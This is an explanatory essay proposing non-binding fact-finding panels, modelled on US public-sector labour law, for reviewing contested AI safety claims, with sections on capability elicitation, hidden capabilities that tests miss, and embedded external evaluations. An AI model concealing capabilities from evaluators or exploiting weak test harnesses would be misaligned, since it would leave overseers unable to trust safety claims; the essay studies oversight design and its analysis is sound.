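# Non-binding fact-finding panels from labour disputes as a model for reviewing contested safety claims at AI developers

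## What is non-binding fact-finding, and what would it do at an AI developer?

Non-binding fact-finding is a procedure for labour disputes in which the employer and the union are deadlocked. A panel of one or more neutral outsiders hears both sides, then gives them, and usually the public, a written report with its findings and recommendations for settling the dispute. Neither side has to accept the report. Several American states offer the procedure to public employees such as teachers.

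The same procedure could in principle be used at an AI developer, meaning a company that trains and deploys the most capable general-purpose AI models. Staff and management at these companies sometimes disagree about safety. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reported that many employees doubt their companies can safely release their newest models. A panel could hear both sides, read the test records, question the people who ran the tests and write down what it found, but it could not make the company withdraw anything. The case for such a panel rests on an analogy with pay disputes.

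### Between mediation and arbitration

Fact-finding combines features of mediation and binding arbitration, which are both better known. In mediation, a neutral person helps the two sides reach agreement and issues no formal findings. In binding arbitration, a neutral person or panel makes a decision that the parties must follow. The Illinois Labor Relations Board's glossary calls this "interest arbitration" when the decision concerns the terms of a new contract rather than the meaning of an existing one. Fact-finding includes a hearing, evidence and written reasons, as arbitration does, but the parties don't have to accept the result, just as they don't have to reach agreement in mediation.

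Parties normally try mediation, the gentler procedure, before fact-finding. They first negotiate until they reach an impasse, the point at which talks have stalled and an outside procedure can start. A mediator then tries to help them agree. The Maine Labor Relations Board describes fact-finding as the next step if mediation fails, and PERC's *Fact Finding*, a guide from Washington State's public employment agency, gives the same order for teachers and civil servants.

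Dickinson (2014) points out in *Alternative dispute resolution*, a review of research on these procedures, that binding arbitration guarantees a settlement. Mediation and fact-finding do not. Fact-finding adds to mediation a specific proposal from an outsider, which the two sides may or may not use as the basis for a settlement.

### A pay dispute in San Francisco

The San Francisco school district and its teachers' union began bargaining in March 2025 and jointly declared an impasse that October. Mediation failed in November. In January 2026, a panel made up of a neutral chair, the arbitrator Cheryl Stevens, and one representative of each side held a hearing.

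The Factfinding Panel's *Factfinding Report and Recommendation* (2026) sets out the positions. The district offered raises of 2% a year for three years, conditional on cuts to perks such as paid sabbaticals. The union wanted 4.5% a year for two years and full health cover for employees' families. The panel recommended 3% a year for two years. It thought the district could not afford to write family health cover into the contract, and suggested funding it from an existing local property tax. The district had proposed this during the proceedings, and the union had rejected it.

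Neither side had to accept any of this. Mission Local (2026), a San Francisco news outlet, explained that the report could not prevent or even delay a strike. The union complained in a statement that the report "did not go far enough" (Pena, 2026, *SFUSD facing dire fiscal situation amid looming teachers' strike*). About 6,000 teachers walked out the following Monday, and the two sides reached a deal by Friday.

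The Associated Press' *San Francisco teachers, district reach deal to end first strike in decades* (2026) put the teachers' raise at the equivalent of 5% over two years, less than the panel had recommended. But the teachers also got fully funded family health cover from January 2027. The school district said that the money for this comes from the local property tax, and that the package "leans on several recommendations" in the panel's report (SFUSD, 2026). Union members ratified the deal with 92% in favour (UESF, *Bargaining Updates*, 2026). The parties therefore adopted the panel's source of funding but not its figure for teachers' pay. It is hard to tell how much credit the panel deserves, since a strike came between the report and the deal.

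### Findings, recommendations and orders

California's statute on school disputes, as published by FindLaw, gives a panel two jobs, making findings of fact and recommending terms of settlement. The panel states what is true in its findings and what the parties should do in its recommendations, which the statute calls "advisory only" and the parties may reject.

In San Francisco, the panel found that the district was in a "precarious financial position" and recommended a 3% raise. The finding supports a cautious raise, but it does not show why the raise should be 3% rather than 2.5%. A reader could accept the finding and reject the number, or agree with the number while doubting the panel's account of the district's finances.

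Unlike the panel, a binding arbitrator could have issued an order that the parties had to obey. Under what Dickinson calls conventional arbitration, the arbitrator could have imposed the same 3%, while under final-offer arbitration, the arbitrator would have had to choose one side's last offer.

The San Francisco panel found that the union had not met its burden of proving that the district had more unrestricted money to spend. This was a judgment about the union's evidence, and it left open whether the district had the money. Failure to prove a claim may be good evidence that it is false in a pay dispute, where the accounts exist and an auditor can go through them, but it may be much weaker evidence in a dispute over what an AI system can do.

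### What a disputed safety claim looks like

Suppose staff at an AI developer say that a deployed system (one in use, whether by the public or only inside the company) is unsafe. Management says it is safe, and both sides cite test results. They are arguing over a safety claim, which is a statement that a system's risk is acceptable, together with the evidence offered for it. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes third-party assessments as a way to confirm such claims or add evidence to them.

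For example, in the safety documentation for an August update to GPT-5.6, one of its models, OpenAI reported that neither of the models concerned reached its "High" threshold for AI self-improvement, and that it had therefore applied the same safeguards as before. Staff could object that the measurement understated the models' capability, that the threshold was set too high, or that the existing safeguards were too weak.

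The measurement comes from tests for dangerous abilities. *FUSE* (2026), which proposes a framework for combining such tests, surveys the main types. Some are sets of questions that test for hazardous knowledge, for instance in biology. Others give the model a computer and a task, such as breaking into a network or finishing a long piece of work alone, and record whether it succeeds. In red-teaming, people act as attackers and try to make the system behave harmfully.

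A score on any of these depends on both the model and how the testers set up the test. In its guidance on third-party evaluations, OpenAI calls the setup around a model a "harness" and notes that it can change how the model uses tools, keeps track of information and recovers from mistakes. A model with a poor harness may fail a task it could do with a good one.

Testers therefore need elicitation, which means getting a model to show the most it can do, through prompts, tools, extra computing or further training. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one developer's account of its approach. The developer tests at the highest system settings and uses a version of the model that almost never refuses a request on safety grounds, since a refusal would hide the ability the testers want to measure. It also adds its best scaffolds, which are software that lets a model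 act over many steps. If the company plans to release the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, the testers should train it further, because an attacker could do the same.

The effort put into elicitation can matter more than the choice of model. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers report AI capabilities, cites 2024 work by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. On certain tasks that require a model to act on its own, METR found much larger differences between elicitation methods than between model versions. *Frontier Lag* sensibly concludes that a claim about a model's capabilities is only a claim about one test configuration if it doesn't describe the elicitation used.

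A hidden capability is something a model can do that the tests run so far have not shown. For example, a model might fail fifty times to break into a practice network, then succeed on the next attempt, without retraining, because an engineer has given it better tools. Breaking in was a hidden capability during the fifty failures. A success shows that a model can do something, but a failure shows only that it did not do it under those conditions.

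Developers know this, though they can describe their test results in opposite ways. The framework quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* treats any one round of elicitation as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling". OpenAI's documentation for the GPT-5.6 update describes tests at maximum reasoning effort as a way to get "an upper bound of capabilities". Both can be right, because maximum effort may show the most that a model will do in the tested setup but not what it would do in a better one. At a hearing, management would probably cite the upper bound and staff would cite the lower bound.

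### Four disagreements inside one question

The question "Is the system safe?" can involve at least four separate disagreements, and a panel would be much better at handling some of them than others.

The sides may disagree about what was done, such as whether the testers used the version that customers now have, whether they removed the model's refusals before testing, or whether somebody saw a worrying result and left it out of the summary. A panel with access to logs and witnesses is well placed to settle these questions.

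They may agree on all of that but still disagree about what the evidence shows. In San Francisco the two sides compared teachers' pay across mostly the same school districts. The union's charts put its members near the bottom and the district's put them near the top, and the panel remarked that the answer depended on which comparison one accepted. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how far AI was speeding up the company's own research, met a similar problem. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR wrote that much of that evidence had "multiple plausible interpretations", and researchers on both sides were unsure what to make of it. A panel whose members have the technical skill can argue for one reading over another in such cases, but it should not expect the losing side to accept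 that it was wrong.

Disagreements about what will happen are even harder to resolve. The San Francisco panel had to guess whether state overseers would approve a 3% raise. At an AI developer, the sides might differ over whether attackers will get around a safeguard, or whether researchers will learn to control the next models in time. Mills found insiders split on whether that last problem can be solved at all. The company's files cannot settle a forecast, but a panel can ask each side for its assumptions and check whether they are consistent.

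Finally, the sides may disagree about how much risk is acceptable. San Francisco's superintendent said that the district "will not touch" its reserves. The union's member of the panel protested that the district had put aside five times what the state recommends, Mission Local reported. Two people could agree on the district's finances and still disagree about how much it should hold in reserve. Similarly, an engineer and an executive might agree that a system has a one in a thousand chance of contributing to a serious attack this year, but disagree about whether to keep it running. A panel may recommend an answer, but presenting it as a finding of fact would be misleading.

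A dispute about a hidden capability fits awkwardly into this scheme. It concerns a present fact about the model, so it seems suited to a fact-finder, but the test that would reveal that fact may not exist yet.

### Has any AI developer set up such a panel?

A search of news coverage up to early December 2026 found no AI developer with a fact-finding panel that staff can trigger. A company might have one that it has not announced.

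The closest AI counterpart to a fact-finding panel is the embedded assessment, in which outside evaluators get employee-like access to a developer's systems, staff and documents. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, published in September 2026 by the AI governance research group GovAI, urged developers to start hosting these reviews immediately. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposed that evaluators build them around verifying or falsifying a developer's safety claims, which is close to what a panel does when it makes findings.

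Anthropic and OpenAI have started to do this. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the company had begun to give a METR team this kind of access and that METR would publish its results. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that embedded evaluators can speak directly to employees, but acknowledges that no standards yet exist for what they should see or how they should report it. OpenAI named four outside organisations in November, though its terms look more restrictive. If an employee contacts Apollo Research, one of the four, without advance approval, Apollo must bring OpenAI in before any substantive conversation, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

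Companies run these programmes whether or not anyone inside has objected, whereas a fact-finding panel would start from an objection. The dissenting staff would be a party to the case, with a right to present their evidence and hear management's reply. An embedded assessor may only interview them, or may never meet them.

A staff-triggered panel at an AI developer is therefore a proposal by analogy, with no working example. The analogy also has an important weakness. A pay dispute ends when both sides sign a contract, so each side needs the other's agreement, but an AI developer's management can decide to keep a system running without anyone else signing off.

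## How does a panel get from impasse to a published report?

School boards in New Jersey once had a similar power. If talks failed and the state's procedures had been exhausted, a board could impose its last offer on its teachers. The New Jersey Public Employment Relations Commission's *Report to the Governor and the Legislature* (2008) reports eleven recorded cases since 1977. In 2003 the legislature banned the practice in schools and required fact-finding there whenever mediation fails.

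Other states' versions of the procedure follow much the same main steps, but the details determine how easily an unwilling employer can avoid or ignore a panel.

### Declaring an impasse

Usually a public agency decides whether talks have reached an impasse. The Massachusetts General Court's statute *Impasses in negotiations* lets either side ask the state labour board for a ruling. The board has ten days to investigate, and if it misses that deadline, the law presumes an impasse. New York's board can also step in without a request, according to the New York State Senate's *Resolution of disputes in the course of collective negotiations*.

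Some states tie the timetable to the employer's budget deadline. In Pennsylvania, whose statute appears in FindLaw's *Fact-finding panels*, the state's mediation bureau must report a continuing deadlock to the labour board after twenty days of mediation, or at the latest 130 days before the budget is due. The board may then appoint a panel. A safety dispute has no budget deadline, but a planned release date could serve the same purpose.

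The Illinois statute is more cautious and allows fact-finding only "by mutual consent", so an employer who doesn't want a report can refuse to take part. An AI developer would probably find this version the easiest to adopt, but dissenting staff would get little from it, since management could veto any case likely to embarrass it.

### Choosing the fact finder

Many of these laws provide for a single fact finder rather than a panel of three. To make the choice acceptable to both sides, several states let them strike names from a list. In New Jersey, the state normally sends out three names, and each side may strike one and rank the other two. Maryland's statute on community colleges, in the copy published by the legal research site Counsel Stack, provides for five names and two strikes each. In Massachusetts, according to the state's guide to fact-finding, there are seven names and up to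 three strikes each. Each list has one more name than the total number of strikes, so at least one name always remains and neither side can prevent an appointment.

Massachusetts also disqualifies anyone who has represented an employer or a union in the past twelve months. Such care matters because the parties' willingness to accept a panel's members might be a major factor in whether they accept its recommendations. Arvid Anderson, who chaired New York City's Office of Collective Bargaining, made this point in his 1969 survey of the procedure, *The Use of Fact-Finding in Dispute Settlement*. He also noted that most fact finders were arbitrators and mediators by profession, and that those from private industry had to learn the jargon of the civil service and the schools before they could follow the issues. A labour arbitrator would have to learn much more to follow a dispute about an AI system.

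### Fixing the issues

Someone also has to decide which issues are in dispute. In Illinois, the fact finder decides this at the start. The Ohio Revised Code's *Settlement of dispute between exclusive representative and public employer* requires each side to list the unresolved issues in writing, with its position on each.

In New York City, a separate board, rather than the panel itself, decided which subjects a panel could consider. The city's social workers had made 244 bargaining demands, and the city objected to letting a panel consider 151 of them. The board ruled that both sides had to agree before a panel could consider a subject on which the law did not require bargaining. City law also reserved a long list of decisions to management, including "the technology of performing its work", but it left the practical effects of those decisions on employees open to bargaining. The board therefore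 held that a panel could recommend how many firefighters the city should employ, but only after there was proof of an unduly heavy workload and the city had had a chance to correct it.

Management at an AI developer could also argue that the choice of which systems to deploy is a business decision. New York City's compromise would not help the staff much. It let a panel take up a dispute when a management decision affected the employees themselves, but most of the people a dangerous AI system might harm don't work for the developer.

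### Evidence and the hearing

The law usually gives a panel some way to obtain evidence without relying on the parties' goodwill. In Illinois the labour board issues subpoenas, which are orders to testify or hand over documents, and the fact finder can put witnesses under oath. New Jersey's fact finders can issue subpoenas themselves. Vermont's law on municipal workers, also published by FindLaw, requires both sides to give the fact finder any relevant records he or she requests.

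Under the Massachusetts Department of Labor Relations' *Rules for Interest Mediation, Fact-Finding and Interest Arbitration in Disputes*, the side that asked for fact-finding normally presents its case first. Each side may bring a lawyer and may finish with an oral argument or a written brief. If one side stays away, the fact finder can go ahead without it, so an employer cannot stop the case by refusing to attend. The fact finder can then look for further evidence independently, but must show it to the side that did appear and let that side respond.

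Massachusetts keeps its hearings closed to the public, while Vermont opens them if any party asks. Closed hearings would suit many AI disputes better, because the evidence might include instructions for making a model behave dangerously.

Some statutes also list the factors for fact finders to weigh. Vermont's list includes the employer's ability to pay, the cost of living and the pay of similar workers elsewhere. Anderson considered it a serious problem that some states had no such criteria. A safety panel could not use Vermont's list, and if it had no list of its own, each side would argue for the standard that favoured its case.

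In Massachusetts, Ohio and Vermont, a fact finder may also try to mediate. Anderson saw nothing wrong with this unless the parties had asked for a purely judicial decision. He reported that Harry Casselman, the most experienced fact finder in Michigan, had resolved 29 of his 30 cases without formal recommendations. Some people in Michigan wanted to separate the roles because the parties had already been through mediation. A safety dispute gives a better reason to separate them. Two sides can reasonably settle on a pay rise halfway between their offers, but a compromise finding on whether the testers removed a model's refusals would be wrong.

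### The deadline and the private period

The time allowed for a report varies widely, as does the point at which the public gets to see it.

| State | Time allowed for the report | When it becomes public |
|---|---|---|
| Ohio | 14 days from appointment, unless both sides agree to more | After either side rejects it |
| Illinois | 45 days from appointment | The fact finder mails the findings to local newspapers, with no set waiting period |
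| Pennsylvania | 40 days from the mediation bureau's notice of deadlock | After either side rejects it |
| Massachusetts | 30 days after the record closes | After 10 days without a settlement |
| Vermont | 30 days after the hearings close | After 10 days without a settlement |
| New York | Due 80 days before the employer's fiscal year ends, or on another date that the board sets | Within 5 days of reaching the parties |

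When the deadline for the report starts to run matters as much as the number of days allowed. If it runs from the panel's appointment, neither side gains time by dragging out the hearing, but the panel could have to report on an AI system before anyone has finished the tests it needs. If it runs from the close of the record, a slow witness can delay the report.

In Massachusetts the report must state each issue, the findings on it, the recommendation and the reasons for it. This makes it harder for a fact finder to pass off a preference as a fact. The report then stays private for ten days while the parties try to agree, so either side can give way without the public knowing what the fact finder thought of its case. Pennsylvania and Ohio instead publish the recommendations when a side rejects them, so each side knows that it would have to defend a rejection in public.

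### Who pays

The two sides split the cost of fact-finding equally in Massachusetts, Vermont and Maryland. In Pennsylvania the state pays half and each side pays a quarter. Anderson reported that New York and Michigan were then paying the whole bill. He argued that if fact-finding was a substitute for striking, "it ought to cost something." He cited research by Edward Krinsky, who found that parties were more willing to skip mediation and go straight to fact-finding where it was free.

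Critics replied that the fees, transcripts and lawyers were a heavy expense for small groups of workers. The same would be true for a few dissenting engineers, who have no union dues to draw on. If the AI developer paid for everything, the cost would no longer deter the engineers, but they might question the panel's independence.

### Accepting or rejecting the report

In Pennsylvania, within ten days of receiving the report, each side must tell the labour board and the other side whether it accepts the recommendations. If either refuses, the panel publishes the report, and both sides must answer again between five and ten days later, after seeing how the public reacted.

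In Ohio, the panel's recommendations become the contract unless three-fifths of the full legislative body, or three-fifths of the union's full membership, votes to reject them within seven days. Not voting therefore has the same effect as voting to accept. In a union with 1,000 members, 600 would have to vote no, so the recommendations would still take effect if 700 voted and 590 of them said no.

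Florida has a similar rule for its version of the fact finder, the special magistrate. Under the Florida Administrative Code's *Approval of Recommended Decision by Parties*, the parties accept every recommendation they do not specifically reject in writing within twenty days, and they must give a reason for each rejection. The recommendations in Ohio and Florida are still non-binding, but the parties must act to reject them, and in Ohio rejection requires a large majority.

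### What happens after a rejection

The mildest outcome is further negotiation. In Massachusetts, the issues go back to the parties, and a state mediator may try again. The employer may not change working conditions on its own until the process is over. In New Jersey's schools, if the parties still have not agreed twenty days after the report, the state appoints a "super conciliator", who can require them to negotiate around the clock and can amend the fact finder's report. The super conciliator's proposals are not binding either.

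New York moves the dispute to the legislature of the government concerned, such as a city council. The chief executive must send the legislature the report and his or her own recommendations. The legislature then holds a public hearing where both sides must explain their positions on the report, and then takes whatever action it thinks is in the public interest. School districts and public universities are exempt from the compulsory hearing.

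Anderson doubted whether this would work if the legislature was the same body that had rejected the recommendations. He also reported that the law professor Donald Wollett thought the arrangement lopsided, because the employer could reject a report but the union could not legally strike. Wollett wanted unions to have the right to strike whenever the employer rejected a report.

At Maryland's community colleges, if the impasse lasts ten days after the report, the state board decides any unresolved contract language that doesn't concern money. It must adopt the employer's final proposal, the union's final proposal or the fact finder's solution, and its choice is binding. Pay is still left to negotiation. Holding out for an extreme position on the issues the board decides is probably risky, because the board can choose a more moderate one.

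Ohio's procedure depends on occupation instead. For police officers, firefighters and certain other employees who may not strike, a conciliator considers the fact finder's report and then makes a binding choice between the two sides' final offers on each issue. Most other public employees may strike after giving ten days' notice.

### Emergency boards on the railways

Railways and airlines come under a separate federal law, the Railway Labor Act. If a dispute threatens to deprive part of the country of essential transport, the federal mediation agency notifies the president, who may appoint an emergency board. The U.S. Code's *Title 45—Railroads* gives the board thirty days to investigate and report. Neither side may change the conditions that led to the dispute without the other's agreement from the board's creation until thirty days after its report. The National Mediation Board's *Presidential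 Emergency Board Overview* says this generally delays strikes and lockouts for sixty days. After that, the unions may strike, and the companies may lock workers out or impose new terms.

Publicly run commuter railways follow a longer version of this procedure, which the Long Island Rail Road and its unions went through in 2025 and 2026. The initial freeze lasts 120 days. If there is no settlement within the first sixty days, each side must testify at a public hearing about why it has not accepted the board's recommendations. At the end of the 120 days, either side or a state governor can ask for a second board. The parties submit final offers to that board within thirty days, and it then has thirty days to choose the more reasonable offer. A final cooling-off period of sixty days follows, so the full procedure can postpone a strike for about 240 days.

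Even then the chosen offer is not binding, but a side that refuses it can lose support during a strike. If the board picks the railway's offer and the employees strike anyway, they lose their railway unemployment benefits during the strike. If it picks the employees' offer and the railway refuses, the railway cannot draw on any agreement for support from other railways during the strike.

In a pay dispute, these freezes leave the old terms in place while the board works. At an AI developer, a freeze would keep a disputed system in use if it had already been deployed, so it would protect people only if staff objected before release.

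### Boards that may not recommend

The Taft-Hartley Act of 1947 created a different kind of board for strikes and lockouts that threaten national health or safety. Under the U.S. Code's *Title 29—Labor*, the president may appoint a board of inquiry that can subpoena witnesses and documents. Its report must set out the facts and each side's position but "shall not contain any recommendations." The president publishes the contents and can then have the attorney general ask a court to halt the strike or lockout.

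If the court issues the order, the board reports again after sixty days on the parties' positions and the employer's last offer. The employees vote on that offer within the next fifteen days, and officials have five more days to certify the result. The court must then lift its order, about eighty days after issuing it, even if the employees rejected the offer. The president can then send Congress recommendations, but the board never makes any.

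Jones (1965), in *The National Emergency Disputes Provisions of the Taft-Hartley Act*, conceded that the procedure generally stopped strikes for a time, but questioned whether it achieved the larger aim of encouraging responsible bargaining. The pause is also weak evidence about the report's value, since the court order stopped the strike.

The ban on recommendations does not cover disputes that threaten a hospital or another health care institution. For these, the same title of the U.S. Code provides for a board that must report findings and recommendations within fifteen days.

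Anderson mentioned the Taft-Hartley restriction but did not directly argue whether facts are useful without recommendations. He used the term "fact-finding" to include recommendations, and his account of why the procedure works depends on them. He thought strikes often began because one side had misjudged what the other could reasonably be expected to accept. A respected outsider who proposes terms can correct that mistake, whereas a neutral summary of the budget might leave both sides as far apart as before.

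In *Fact-finding: its values and limitations*, William Simkin found little value in facts alone. He made an exception for impartial technicians who help the parties with subjects such as insurance and pensions before negotiations begin. An AI safety dispute is closer to this exception than to his general rule, because the technicians answer a specialised question when the parties may not yet have committed to an answer.

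Recommendations also have drawbacks. *The use of fact-finding in public employee disputes settlement. The employer view* complains that some Michigan fact finders substituted their own judgment for that of the responsible officials, and that some simply added to the parties' last positions. Anderson cited a count by Russell Allen showing that fact finders had raised the school board's final offer in 20 of 25 Michigan cases. Allen warned that if school boards came to expect this, they would hold back their real final offers. An AI developer that expected a panel to ask for one more safeguard could likewise keep one in reserve.

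Findings without recommendations are more useful when they go to someone with the authority to act on them. The FLRA's *Factfinding*, a guide from the agency that oversees labour relations in the US federal government, describes hearings both with and without recommendations. When there are no recommendations, the fact finder summarises the evidence and the final offers, and a separate panel then usually issues an order. At an AI developer, findings alone might work the same way if they went to a regulator, or to directors who were prepared to overrule management. If they went only to the managers who had already made the decision, the staff would probably want recommendations as well.

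### Where a panel's leverage comes from

Although its findings are not binding, a panel has some power over a reluctant employer. It can compel evidence, so the employer cannot win simply by withholding relevant documents. The deadline also prevents the employer from delaying until the other side gives up, at least where the deadline is counted from the panel's appointment.

Publication is harder to adapt to a private company. Anderson called the settlement of a public employee's dispute "essentially a political decision", and he expected a report to work by putting the pressure of public opinion on city councils, legislatures and union leaders. Voters can remove a city council but not the management of an AI developer, which would instead have to worry about customers, investors, regulators and its own researchers. Some of these people could put a lot of pressure on a company, but only if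 they could understand the report and the company had not redacted the important parts.

Publication also fails if nobody has to respond. Anderson described public employers who received a report and merely filed it. He saw merit in requiring each side to declare, by a fixed date, what it had done about the recommendations, because officials who had to take a position would probably accept them or at least propose a compromise. An AI developer could adopt this rule and keep full authority over deployment. Management could still reject every recommendation, but it would have to give written reasons, which staff could check against the findings.

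## Do findings that nobody must obey change the outcome?

An AI developer might carry on as before even if it had to explain why it rejected a panel's report. The best evidence on whether non-binding reports change the outcome comes from pay disputes. Most pay disputes that reach a panel end in an agreement, often one that resembles what the panel recommended.

It is harder to show that the panel caused the resemblance. A panel usually tries to recommend terms both sides could accept, so the resemblance could arise because the panel correctly predicted what the parties would have agreed to anyway. Laboratory experiments can separate influence from prediction by giving a recommendation to only some bargainers.

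### How a recommendation affects the room for a deal

The main theory covers disputes in which somebody will eventually impose a result. Suppose an employer and a union know that an arbitrator will set the raise if they can't agree. Both expect an award of about 3%, but it could be well above or below that, and both dislike the risk. To avoid it, the union would accept as little as 2.6% and the employer would pay up to 3.4%. Both sides prefer any raise between those figures to arbitration. Economists call this range, which is 0.8 percentage points wide here, the contract zone.

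The economists Henry Farber and Harry Katz analysed this situation in 1979. Dickinson and Hunnicutt (2005), in *Does fact-finding promote settlement?*, added a fact finder who makes a recommendation before the arbitrator decides. In their model the arbitrator's award is a weighted average:

award = γR + (1 − γ)D

R is the fact finder's recommendation, and D is the award the arbitrator would have chosen alone. The weight γ (gamma) lies between 0 and 1, and both sides know it in advance. The arbitrator ignores the recommendation when γ is 0 and adopts it when γ is 1.

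If both sides are risk-averse and hold the same beliefs about the arbitrator, the width of the zone without a fact finder is:

W = ½(a + b)σ²

Here a and b measure how much each side dislikes risk, and σ², the variance of D, measures how unpredictable the arbitrator is. More uncertainty therefore means a wider zone. Once the parties have read the recommendation, only the (1 − γ)D part of the award remains uncertain. Its variance is (1 − γ)²σ², so the zone shrinks to (1 − γ)²W.

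When γ is 0.5, a quarter of the zone remains. In the example, a recommendation of 3% would narrow the zone from 0.8 points to 0.2, leaving a range of 2.9% to 3.1%. A recommendation of 3.4% would leave a zone of the same width, from 3.1% to 3.3%.

The zone is narrower even before the recommendation arrives, because the award will depend on two people's independent judgments and an extreme view from one may partly cancel an extreme view from the other. Dickinson and Hunnicutt assume that both people come from the same pool of neutrals, which gives a width of [γ² + (1 − γ)²]W at this stage.

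| Weight on the recommendation (γ) | Zone before the recommendation | Zone after it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% of W | 100% of W |
| 0.2 | 68% | 64% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 25% |
| 0.8 | 68% | 4% |

A narrow zone leaves the parties less to argue about, but it could also discourage a deal because they have less to fear from waiting. A union that already knows roughly what the arbitrator will award has little reason to make concessions. Dickinson and Hunnicutt take this view but acknowledge that other researchers disagree.

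A recommendation could also help in ways this calculation leaves out. It may serve as a focal point, an idea from the economist Thomas Schelling. Dozens of raises may be acceptable, but only one appears in the report, so each side can expect the other to treat it as the obvious place to settle.

The report may also correct over-optimism. Suppose the union in the example expects the arbitrator to award 3.6%, while the employer expects 2.4%. The union will now hold out for at least 3.2% and the employer will pay no more than 2.8%, so there is no contract zone. The arbitrator can't create one just by giving weight γ to the recommendation. That multiplies the gap between the two expectations by (1 − γ), but it multiplies the amount the sides would give up to avoid risk by (1 − γ)², which is a larger reduction. A zone appears only if the report changes what the parties expect, for instance by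 persuading both that 3% is likely.

### Testing recommendations in the laboratory

Dickinson and Hunnicutt tested the theory on 104 students, whom a computer matched in anonymous pairs. Each pair stayed together for 20 three-minute rounds. In each round, they bargained over a number, x, that determined how $2.00 would be split between them. One student earned half a cent more for every point x fell, and the other earned half a cent more for every point it rose. An x of 500 would split the money equally, but neither student knew this. They could send each other offers but could not talk.

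Each pair played five rounds under each of four sets of rules. Under the simplest set, a pair that failed to agree earned nothing. Under the second set, a computerised arbitrator settled the dispute by drawing x at random from a bell curve centred on 500, with a standard deviation of 60. The other two sets added a fact finder. After 90 seconds, both students saw a suggested x, drawn from the same curve. If they still could not agree, the arbitrator's award combined that suggestion with a new draw, giving the suggestion a weight of 20% in one version and 80% in the other.

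With a fact finder, the students failed to agree in 75 of 258 rounds (29%) at the 20% weight and in 86 of 260 (33%) at the 80% weight. Arbitration alone raised the chance of a dispute by about 27 percentage points compared with rounds in which students who disagreed got nothing; fact-finding raised it by less. The benefit of a suggestion therefore seems to have outweighed the harm from a narrower contract zone. The higher dispute rate at the 80% weight fits the theory about uncertainty, but the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.33).

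Part of the benefit may have come from the timing rather than the suggestion. In the fact-finding rounds, students reached most of their agreements before seeing any suggestion (106 of 183 at the lower weight and 115 of 174 at the higher one). Deals surged just before the 90-second mark, as they did at the end of the round. A panel might similarly help by giving the parties a date to settle by, whatever it later recommends.

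The suggestions did seem to influence some of the later deals. Dickinson and Hunnicutt looked at rounds in which the suggested x was at least 60 points from 500 and the students then reached agreement. The agreed figure was within 60 points of the suggestion in 9 of 24 such rounds at the 20% weight and in 11 of 21 at the 80% weight. There were few rounds, but the results indicate a real effect, since an equal split would have been outside that range or at its edge.

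In 2010, Dickinson and Hunnicutt's *Nonbinding Recommendations* reported a later experiment, with 77 pairs, on why suggestions work. This time they included suggestions that the arbitrator would completely ignore and suggestions in rounds with no arbitrator. In most of the arbitration rounds, the arbitrator also gave some weight to the students' final offers, and more weight the closer together those offers were.

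| If the pair did not agree | Suggestion halfway through | Rounds ending in a dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Both earned nothing | None | 11% |
| Both earned nothing | Yes | 11% |
| Arbitrator ignored final offers | None | 40% |
| Arbitrator considered final offers | None | 50% |
| Arbitrator considered final offers | Yes, but with no weight | 36% |
| Arbitrator considered final offers | Yes, with 20% weight | 42% |
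| Arbitrator considered final offers | Yes, with 50% weight | 43% |
| Arbitrator considered final offers | Yes, with 80% weight | 37% |

The comparison between 50% and 36% is the most informative because the arbitrator behaved identically in both cases, so the suggestion could only have worked by influencing the students. After controlling for experience and past disputes, Dickinson and Hunnicutt found that the difference just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.06).

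Suggestions made no difference when there was no arbitrator. Dickinson and Hunnicutt conclude that a suggestion helps by correcting bargainers' beliefs about the later decision, rather than by giving them a number to focus on. If they are right, a panel would probably be less effective at an AI developer where management alone decides what happens next, because its report would reveal nothing about a later ruling. The evidence isn't conclusive, because only 11% of rounds with neither an arbitrator nor a suggestion ended in a dispute, which left little room for improvement.

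A more recent experiment in France found that conciliation had no average effect on the chance of agreement. Pairs had 60 seconds to divide a €10 loss. If they failed, the computer imposed a random split and charged each of them another €1. In some sessions, a third participant acted as conciliator and could suggest splits. The conciliator knew what the computer would impose and had no money at stake. Across 1,670 negotiations, conciliation changed the failure rate by about two percentage points or less in the main analysis, a difference chance could explain. Pairs with a conciliator did reach agreement faster and with fewer offers.

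The French experiment had an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 15 percentage points, about the size of the main difference in Dickinson and Hunnicutt's second study, so it could have missed a smaller benefit. Its conciliators were also ordinary participants whose suggestions had no special standing. The experiments suggest that a recommendation can help when it gives the parties information about a later decision, but that suggestions from a neutral person don't reliably help on their own.

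### What happened in New York and Wisconsin

Real disputes involve more money and more experienced bargainers, but they are not assigned to panels at random, because panels hear the cases that mediation failed to settle.

New York's Taylor Law, which took effect in 1967, banned strikes by public employees and provided mediation and fact-finding. In *The Outcome of Impasse Procedures in New York Schools*, Drotning and Lipsky (1971) counted 569 cases that the state closed in 1969, about 80% of them in schools. Mediation settled 258. Another 53 ended during fact-finding without a report. In 93 cases the parties accepted the fact finder's report unchanged, and in 135 they settled on a modified version.

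About 41% of the reports became the settlement as written. The proportion rose to 57% in the first nine months of 1970, when the parties accepted 75 reports unchanged and modified 56. Drotning and Lipsky were unsure how to score these outcomes, because a modified report might mean either that the fact finder had got it wrong or that the parties had improved on it.

They also warned against judging the law by the absence of strikes, since strikers faced heavy penalties and could lose two days' pay for each day they were on strike. They preferred to ask whether the procedures encouraged the parties to settle their own disputes or led them to wait for an outsider.

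Word (1975), in *On the Evolution of Factfinding in Public Employee Negotiations*, used questionnaires sent to union and management negotiators to compare cases in New York and Wisconsin from the late 1960s with cases from the early 1970s. One or both sides rejected the factfinding report in 39% of the earlier cases and at least 60% of the later ones. The increase was mostly due to a change in New York.

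In both periods, the parties still reached agreement in more than 80% of the cases in which at least one of them had rejected the report. In two-thirds of the rejection cases, they said the result moderately to substantially matched the recommendations. Nine cases in the later group never reached agreement. Employers imposed terms in six, a legislative body decided two, and the union disbanded in one.

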